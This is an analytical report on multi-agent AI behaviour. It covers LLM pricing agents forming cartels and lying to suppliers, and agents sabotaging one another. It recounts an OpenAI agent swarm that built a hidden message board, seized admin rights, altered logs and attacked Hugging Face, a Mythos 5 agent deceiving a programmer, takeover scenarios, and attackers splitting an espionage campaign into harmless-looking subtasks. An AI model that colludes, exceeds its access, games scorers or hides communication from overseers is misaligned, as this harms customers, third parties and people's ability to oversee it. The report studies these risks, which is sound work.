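Other definitions drop one of these conditions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research on "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning prices above the competitive level that algorithms reach without being designed by humans to collude. This definition depends only on the result, so it could include agents that merely think alike. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, discusses about 18,000 posts that agents left on a public wiki. It counts as collusion any cooperation that gains agents an advantage their developers did not intend, even if it harms no one.

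### Why sellers undercut, and why they stop

Anthropic tested collusion with a Bertrand game, a standard model of competition in which sellers of the same product each set a price and buyers prefer the cheapest. The three to eight agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

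This would be collusion in a real market. Telling an agent to make a profit doesn't permit it to fix prices, just as asking one to repair the billing program doesn't permit it to use an administrator's password.

Agents have an incentive both to make such agreements and to break them. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, had three models compete at selling drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them charge less than $2.15. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

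Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day, always from the cheapest seller, and split evenly between sellers with equal prices. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles at a profit of 65 cents a bottle, or $65 a day. A seller that charges $2.14 while the others keep to the agreement sells all 300 at a profit of 64 cents a bottle and makes $192. If trading lasts only one day, undercutting nearly triples the seller's profit.

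If trading continues, the others can respond. Suppose they sell at cost from the next day on, so that nobody makes a profit again. Let δ be the probability that each day of trading is followed by another. A seller that keeps the agreement can expect a total of

65 + 65δ + 65δ² + … = 65/(1 − δ)

dollars, while one that breaks it gets $192 and nothing more. Keeping the agreement pays better if δ is above about 0.66. With eight sellers, each would make only about $24 a day under the agreement, and δ would have to be above 0.87. Economists have long predicted that collusion is harder with more sellers, and laboratory experiments confirm it, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes. The end date also has to be uncertain. If everyone knows which day is the last, undercutting pays on that day, so the threat of punishment no longer protects the day before, and the agreement unravels back to the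 start.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict without a market. Each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. When Anthropic let agents communicate while playing it repeatedly, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies of a model therefore don't reliably help each other, even when they can talk and would all benefit from cooperating.

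### Is matching public prices collusion?

Anthropic also ran the pricing game without any direct channel between the agents. The agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny, and Anthropic calls this collusion too.

Identical prices don't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs also end up with identical prices when they compete hard, though competition drives those prices down towards cost. Two further findings would prove it: that prices stayed well above the competitive level, and that an agent that undercut the others could expect them to retaliate. Calvano and colleagues found both in 2020 with simple learning algorithms. After one algorithm cut its price, the others punished it and then went back to the high price, a pattern that *Who Leads and Who Collects* calls the signature of tacit collusion. Anthropic published neither the prices in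 its game nor what happened after an agent undercut the others. A simple test would be to add a scripted seller that cuts its price once, and see whether the others start a short price war and then return to the old price.

If agents selling to the same buyers each keep their prices high only because they expect the others to do the same, they are colluding, even if they never send each other a message. The buyers lose as much as they would under a secret agreement. A court might still disagree that this is collusion, since competition law generally requires an agreement and allows firms to read each other's price lists.

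Other research makes this reading of Anthropic's result more plausible. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that sellers with no explicit communication channel could drift into keeping prices high. Warnings not to collude often failed when collusion was profitable and nothing in the environment enforced the warning. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) cites an earlier study by Fish and colleagues in which language models reached collusive prices on their own, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that they may do so faster than older learning algorithms. Language models start with an advantage because their training data include textbooks on how firms avoid price wars.

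Evidence from real markets comes from older pricing software. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, profit margins rose after both adopted such software but not when only one did. Companies began using language models to set prices only recently, so there are no comparable data yet.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

Agents with conflicting instructions can do damage without colluding. Anthropic had seen this in real use and built an experiment to study it. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. The live program could be in only one of the three languages, so at most one agent could do what its user had asked. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

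All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own software as a rival's. Some of the software they wrote for this copied itself.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: settlement by force, where one agent locked the others out; settlement by passivity, where all but one gave up; a truce, where all three agreed; and no settlement. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 of 120. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or had no settlement, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

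The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some episodes, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview first won by force, then restored the others' access and made peace. The more capable models were better at locking rivals out, so they could do serious harm before they reconsidered. On a company's real system, the damage from an outage would remain even if the model apologised two hours later.

Anthropic suspects two causes. First, a model may not consider what the other agents want and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating in the name of their instructions. Second, developers want agents to get past obstacles without help, and an agent may treat another agent's work as one more obstacle. Getting better at removing obstacles does not necessarily make an agent better at recognising when to stop and ask. Both explanations fit the results,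 but the experiment did not test them separately, and the models differ in much more than general ability.

Some truces served the users better than others. In many, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to decide. But in several episodes Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to compare how well the program ran in each language. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The two losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but it comes close to collusion, because the agents made a decision among themselves that belonged to their three users.

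### Cartels in a simulated vending business

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers by email, negotiates, sets prices and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can write to each other. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in this version. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

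Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 states that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty and other bad behaviour. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but the model did worse in business than Opus 4.7. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also agreed to pay suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 had negotiated.

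| Reasoning setting | Opus 4.7, final balance | Opus 4.8, final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |

The top row exaggerates the effect of the training. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 forgot more on the maximum setting because its long reasoning filled its context, forcing it to condense its notes more often.

The explanation also accounts for dishonesty better than for cartels. Anderson writes that the bad behaviours disappeared once Anthropic removed the training, but Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often. In one run, it agreed with its rivals to raise the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and threatened a price war against agents that charged less. When it turned down a cartel, it usually cited the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics.

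Cartels then became more common again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination.

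Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". It often noted that its customers were simulated, so these games are uncertain evidence of how a model would treat real customers. However, a model that uses this as an excuse could also mistake a real market for a simulation.

GPT-5.5 won an Arena round without a cartel by charging less, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Cartels are also not unique to Claude, since GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a $2.15 price floor and then broke it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record on the benchmark while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

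In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games without colluding, but all three deceived their suppliers (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Four games are too few to conclude that newer models have stopped forming cartels.

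### Emergence AI's simulations

Also in September, Emergence AI, which builds agents and orchestration systems for businesses, published eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. Its main finding, as reported in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026), was that agents can easily team up to get around safety restrictions. After an earlier set of simulations in May, the company argued that the safeguards inside models are insufficient and called for stronger guardrails "grounded in formal verification", according to Tech Monitor. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells such systems, which is a reason to want others to repeat the work.

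Eight simulations can prove that agents can team up in this way, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens. Even if all eight had used the same set-up and ended in collusion, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 69%. To show that teaming up is what defeats the restrictions, an experiment must also test single agents on the same task with the same computing budget.

In May, Emergence AI ran five simulated societies, each with a different model behind its agents. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Grok's agents committed 180 crimes and died out within four days, while Claude's society was the safest. These simulations were similarly limited because there was only one society per model, so a few early events could account for much of the difference. Claude's good record did not carry over to the vending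 machines, where the incentives were different.

### Three aims that pull against each other

Developers want agents that resist exploitation, cooperate when they should and never collude. Training for one aim can damage another. For example, Opus 4.7 was dishonest but hard to cheat, and the more honest Opus 4.8 was easy to cheat.

Anderson expects each kind of training to have its own side effects. Agents that learn to work as subagents may become too willing to defer to other agents, which would make large-scale collusion easier. Competitive training may teach agents to exploit others, and training to resist manipulation may make them keep pursuing a goal when a person tries to correct them. If developers reward each member of a team for its own contribution, agents have a reason to exaggerate what they did and hide useful work from their teammates. Adding a model that penalises bad behaviour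 does not remove the incentive, because agents can avoid the penalty by hiding the behaviour better instead of stopping it.

The aims are hard to separate because cooperation and collusion use many of the same skills. Subagents that share a file must predict each other's actions, keep their promises and respond when one of them breaks an agreement. Sellers need the same abilities to collude on keeping prices high. Whether the result is acceptable depends on what the operators allowed and on who outside the group is harmed, so an agent has to consider both before it agrees to anything.

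Because warnings often fail, Huang, Jiang and colleagues recommend building limits into the environment, for example through audits and market rules that make collusion unprofitable. In the pricing game, closing the private channel did not stop the agents from matching prices. Hiding the public listings might have, but buyers need those listings to find the cheapest seller.

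## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face

The agents in the pricing game could use only channels that Anthropic had set up. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from each other completely. About 1,200 of them still met on a message board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

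Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the main period, from 7 to 13 July, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day in August, goes back to the spring.

### A storage service becomes a message board

Most of the agents had no direct internet access. When they needed software packages, they got them from Artifactory, a storage service inside OpenAI's research network. Many agents shared one login, and the service did not separate their activity.

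On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. According to OpenAI, it reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and saved a note in Artifactory asking for an upload. The next day other agents found notes like this one and began to leave their own, which they could do without breaking into anything.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
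|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left the first notes and found each other's | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with information from the notes | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the board |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | An alert led responders to the board, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | A second alert; OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board |
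| 8 July | Built a new board | Nothing recorded |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face, which shut them out on 13 July | Nothing recorded |
| 19–20 July | Broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems | A third alert; a day later OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

So responders had seen the board by 27 June. But OpenAI writes that when it rebuilt the service in July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

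The rebuild deleted the messages but did not change the models. Testing resumed on 7 July with ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks described earlier. By the next day, agents had discovered that they could create folders in the new service and use the folder names to write messages.

One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, started the main board that evening. It had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 did not realise that it had started this, and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. By the end of 13 July, the board held over 70,000 messages and files.

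### Succession, assignments and rules

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over the research and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent read that the founder had already inspected one piece of source code, and did not repeat the work. An agent's work normally ends with its run, but here another agent continued the founder's work.

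The successor decided to delegate, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, but even 15% would be a large share for an agent that nobody had put in charge. The swarm had produced its own orchestrator, and later several more, which divided the attack on Hugging Face into "lanes".

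The agents also made rules for shared files and tools. They used HOLD to tell others to wait and VETO to block a proposed action, and an "owner" looked after a particular resource. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write a certain file. The file disappeared, and B did not answer. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D.

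The rules did not always work this well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, took their silence as consent and went ahead. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

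New conventions spread partly by copying and partly because similar agents had the same idea. The first personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for one agent, stayed empty. Five hours later, a second agent invented the mailbox again, apparently without having seen the first. A third agent then saw a mailbox and explicitly copied it, and its own mailbox eventually received over 100 entries.

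It is hard to say how much this organisation achieved. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running single agent would probably have missed. However, before the attack the group spent most of its effort trying to get past a check on how agents had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check; the agents had inferred it from the research paper on ExploitGym. The hundreds of agents did not correct this mistake because they relied on the same paper, and an agent that submitted an answer to see whether the check existed would have ended its run.

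### Agents that risked their own task

For the same reason, the group could settle some questions only through experiments that might end the run of the agent that tried them. The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, mainly agents with little budget left. One agent promised to take part, then asked for a two-hour delay. A recruiter replied that the agent had no chance of passing anyway and that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent appears to have gone ahead. Another agent still had a very large budget but came to the same conclusion: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

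A weak preference for helping other agents would be enough to explain this, though it looks like strong loyalty to the group. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing its task, and that ending its run would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. Ending its run would lose it 0.02 expected passes and gain the others three in total. An agent that cared only about its own score would keep going, but one that valued another agent's pass at even 1% of its own would stop, because 1% of three is 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 it would lose.

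Agents with more to lose were more careful. The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments called off its attempt minutes before the end because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit. This difference in stakes may also explain the contrast with the betrayals in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, since many agents on the board believed they had almost nothing left to gain by acting alone.

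### Why they joined the attack

The attack began as a side project when the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful information and asked whether anyone had login details for the site. On 10 July another agent found working credentials that users had exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got into one of Hugging Face's servers, and others repeated the method. Within hours, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

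That last figure applies to the 533 agents that were on the board as the attack took off. About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined, but at most about 50 of them were in this group, so nearly all the agents present at the time took part.

Wijk and colleagues had a model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive it found:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
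|---|---|
| Access to the scoring program or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the chance was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, few agents joined because another agent told them to, and most expected to find something useful, though often without a clear idea what. The group could still have influenced them. Each agent learned from the same board that the attack worked and that others were joining, so we cannot tell from the timing whether agents joined because they saw a new opportunity or because they were imitating others.

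Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. The agent quoted earlier recognised this too but continued, citing its peers and the impossibility of its task. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

In one case the group's own rules prevented harm. An agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent obeyed. But agents could also use the same rules in place of permission from OpenAI. One agent obtained credentials for a cloud service, noted that the board had issued no HOLD, and concluded that it was free to find out what the credentials gave access to.

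No agent tried to alert a person. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one.

### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI says more simply that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues classified about 60% of the agents in their sample as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. The gap is smaller than it appears, because almost all the agents mentioned both. A record of an earlier attempt could contain an answer and show how the scorer had treated it. Still, the investigators' version fits the board's earlier work better, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution and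 so had little reason to search for one.

The two accounts also differ on whether agents managed to falsify the record of their actions. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The investigators found altered entries in at least 96 of the records OpenAI had given them, all of them small tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI missed these cases, or if its graders and monitors read a different set of logs.

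A third difference is over how exceptional the incident was. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required a rare combination of events, but several of its researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. Although the scale of the attack was new, agents had been looking for each other in this way for two months.

### What caused it

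Unsolvable tasks are the best-supported cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The first notes in May similarly arose from a task that depended on a file the agent could not reach.

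However, having an impossible task was far from enough to make an agent take part. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had unsolved tasks. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from this group, nearly three-quarters of the group never took part.

Persistence explains part of the difference. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board, unsurprisingly, since an agent that gives up early has no time to find it. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't prove that the internal model was more inclined to attack, because neither account gives the number of agents of each kind that OpenAI launched.

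Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour directly. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the timestamp and received its reward. OpenAI found that agents increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings without authorisation during training runs that contributed to the internal model.

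Reward hacking explains why agents cheated, but OpenAI points to training in teamwork to explain why they did so together. Its models learn to exchange information through an official tool, and OpenAI believes some of them extended the habit to channels of their own. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The internal model had also trained during the weeks when the first board existed.

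This explanation is plausible but untested. Persistence, cheating and teamwork all come from the training of the same model, so we cannot tell from the incident how much each contributed. A test would train otherwise identical models with and without the teamwork exercises, give them the same impossible tasks, and count how many look for other agents.

The last contributing factor was reduced safeguards. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking, the automatic reviewer described earlier, or the instructions its products give a model about staying within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, restoring its products' instructions and scaffold reduced the models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

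That is a large effect for an ordinary prompt and scaffold, and it suggests that the models' behaviour depended heavily on the setting. The effect on a group is less clear. If fewer agents were willing to cheat, a board might never become active. But a single agent found the credentials that hundreds later used, so a hundredfold drop in how often agents start an attack may not reduce the damage a hundredfold.

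### Mythos 5 in a British test

Another incident later the same month involved a different company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

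One Mythos 5 agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left behind accounts and files, with instructions, which later agents found and used. This resembles the founder's handover to its successor, but it was much smaller and lacked the elaborate rules.

The causes also overlap. The agents were persistent, AISI had switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. But AISI adds that in some runs an agent went beyond its limits even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. Removing impossible tasks from a test would therefore help but not fully solve the problem. The incident also makes it harder to blame something peculiar to OpenAI's training, although Anderson thinks Anthropic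 probably trains its models as subagents in a similar way.

The British case was worse in its deception of people. A Mythos 5 agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. Most of the unsanctioned actions were part of this one agent's efforts. The OpenAI swarm was far larger, but as far as the investigators could tell, it seldom tried to deceive people, and its few clear attempts were mostly misleading labels on malicious files.

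### Do such swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that swarms that form without permission will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they started from. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection, and concedes that this incident is mixed evidence for them.

The argument from formation is that an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources than it has, so it is more likely to seek help. The agents on the board did look for others when they got stuck, but they were stuck on a faulty test and had only the modest goal of passing it. Anderson expects more capable models to get stuck mainly on ambitious goals, and so expects future swarms to tend to form around such goals. But small tasks that happen to be impossible will still stop agents, however capable they become. Recruiting also depends on having something in common. The board grew quickly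 because hundreds of agents had the same problem, whereas an agent with an unusual, ambitious plan might find few partners.

Once a swarm exists, its goals may drift. If its members occasionally pick up new goals, those that call for more influence should spread furthest, because the agents that hold them try hardest to win others over. In this case the final goal hardly changed. The agents wanted to pass ExploitGym from the first evening until most of them stopped on 12 July. Their methods changed a great deal, from asking for ideas to breaking into another company, and two-thirds of the agents in the investigators' sample wanted infrastructure or credentials for general use. It made little difference to Hugging Face that the purpose was trivial. Even if Anderson's claim about goals is wrong, his conclusion about danger partly holds, because a swarm can do serious damage by pursuing a narrow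 goal with ambitious means.

The third reason is that shutting swarms down favours the ones that are hardest to remove. If an operator stops eight of ten swarms and later agents learn from the two that escaped, persistence and secrecy will become more common. Anderson sees a hint of this in the way agents rebuilt their board after OpenAI had cleared it. He says OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, but according to OpenAI's report, its responders had found it on 27 June. More importantly, OpenAI had erased the messages, so the second board was not a continuation of the first. The models still tended to look for each other, and new agents started again with a different method.

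On 19 July, agents running another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. This made the later agents more powerful but didn't give them a larger goal. The clearest selection took place in training, where rewards favoured whatever raised an agent's score. That can strengthen cheating and communication, but it would favour ambition only where ambition helped with the task.

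Cotra, one of the outside investigators, is more worried about the next step. In a passage quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, she writes that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to do this within six months, and finds it plausible that such a group could eventually take control. The July swarm had the scale and cooperation, but its final goal was small and it made little effort to hide from people. The Mythos 5 agent persistently deceived people, but worked mostly alone. Her scenario requires a group that combines these traits and has a goal that continues after the task ends.

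## Whether safe agents make a safe group

The Hugging Face attack is poor evidence about what happens when well-behaved agents form a group because, as Anderson notes, an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. A developer who has carefully tested a model on its own worries instead that agents that are each safe may still do harm as a group.

Compositional safety is the property that a group is safe whenever each of its members is safe. If it held, a developer could test one agent and then run a thousand. The argument for it is short:

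1. Each agent refuses to do anything harmful.
2. A group does nothing except what its members do.
3. Therefore the group does no harm.

### Harm in the combination

Safe agents can make an unsafe group. Although a group does only what its members do, a harmful combination of acts often contains no act that is harmful by itself.

Suppose an orchestrator assigns three improvements to a billing program. One subagent makes the program retry failed payments every hour, so that customers don't lose service over a brief fault at their bank. Another adds a $5 fee for each failed payment, which the contract allows. The third collects all billing notices into a weekly email, because customers complained about getting too many. Hourly retries would cost the customer nothing without the fee, and the fee would cost only $5 a month if the program tried the card once a month. With all three changes, a customer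 whose card has expired pays 24 fees a day, or $120, and owes $840 by the time the first email arrives a week later. Each subagent did a reasonable job, but none saw the other two assignments.

Even a safe agent can refuse only what it recognises as harmful from its context. The subagent that added the fee might well have objected if it had known about the hourly retries. Tests of a single agent also leave out much of what it will read in a group, such as fragments of a job or a record of unsafe work already under way.

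A group of agents can also reach a wrong conclusion from accurate observations. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (2026) gives an example in which five smart objects each observe a real pattern but together mistake a correlation for a cause.

A group may also be able to do things that no member can do alone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes hypothetical attackers who would give up on an unfamiliar computer system without expert help. An aligned AI explains the system's architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each kind of help is permissible, but together they make a break-in much more likely. One model could give all this help in separate conversations, so the example doesn't require a group of agents. The harm goes unnoticed because no single call contains the whole plan.

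### An espionage campaign in pieces

Attackers have exploited this weakness. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators used Claude to split each attack into technical tasks for subagents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the subagents had no information about the wider purpose. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and Anthropic estimates that people had to make perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

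The operators also falsely claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms. Using someone's password or copying a database is acceptable only if the owner has agreed, so even a subagent that saw only one such task needed a reason to think it was allowed. The lie provided that reason, and dividing the work hid the pattern that might have exposed the lie. Anthropic does not say how Claude responded to the same story when it could see the whole attack, so we cannot tell how much the lie and the division of work each contributed.

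The GTG-1002 campaign is an imperfect test of whether safe agents make a safe group, because the people directing the agents were malicious. It still shows that training each agent to refuse harmful requests did not protect the whole system. The campaign was eventually detected because of its sustained activity, a pattern formed by many requests together.

### Business teams with nobody trying to deceive them

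In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared AI organisations with single agents running the same model. They define an AI organisation as a set of agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. Both groups did the same 12 tasks, each with an ordinary business goal that conflicted with an ethical limit.

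Ten of the tasks were set in a consultancy whose clients asked for plans to do things like sell more painkillers or shrink their workforce. The researchers based these requests on actions that US federal agencies had taken against companies. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one playing a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent was given a list of the same roles and had to simulate the team's discussion before writing its proposal. Seven grader models from different companies scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics criteria came from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, so "aligned" here means following the developer's published rules.

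In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a software job among coding agents, which approved each other's work. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false articles tended to get more views. Its ethics score depended on the share of false articles it recommended. The other program decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the ethics score depended on how many cases the program missed. Both ethics scores came from running the programs, without a grader model.

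The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organisations' scores differed from the single agents' by these amounts:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
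| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations got better business results but behaved worse in all three settings. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two of them.

#### Is the gap real?

About a fifth of the consultancy gap arises because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a very high ethics score. On the original seven-point scale, single agents running Opus 4.1 led by 2.92 points, and by 2.27 with all refusals left out.

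The grader models might also have rewarded cautious wording. To check this, the researchers asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the grader models for the same proposals. Only one person rated each proposal, and none was an ethicist, but the gap between single agents and organisations is large enough to remain even if the ratings are quite noisy.

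The researchers also built 90 versions of the consultancy, with three to 16 agents and different lines of communication, and found that the structure made little difference, while the choice of model made much more. Claude Sonnet 4 had similarly large gaps. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organisation, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to format their emails correctly. When the researchers graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published rules, a gap appeared in only some scenarios.

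A harder problem is that the tasks were designed to make business and ethical goals conflict. A system that pursues the business goal more effectively will therefore tend to score lower on ethics, even if working as a group did not weaken its principles. On the sepsis task, single agents running Opus 4.5 mostly used a simple prompt that led them to treat everyone, which misses nobody but costs far too much. Organisations tried more approaches and found cheaper policies that missed some patients. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing organisations and single agents that reached the same business score.

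#### What went wrong inside the organisations

In one scenario, a bank wanted 25% more profit from consumer loans. It mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities who refinanced repeatedly or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer products. Its answer scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. An organisation of agents proposed finding such customers through low-income postcodes, and scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

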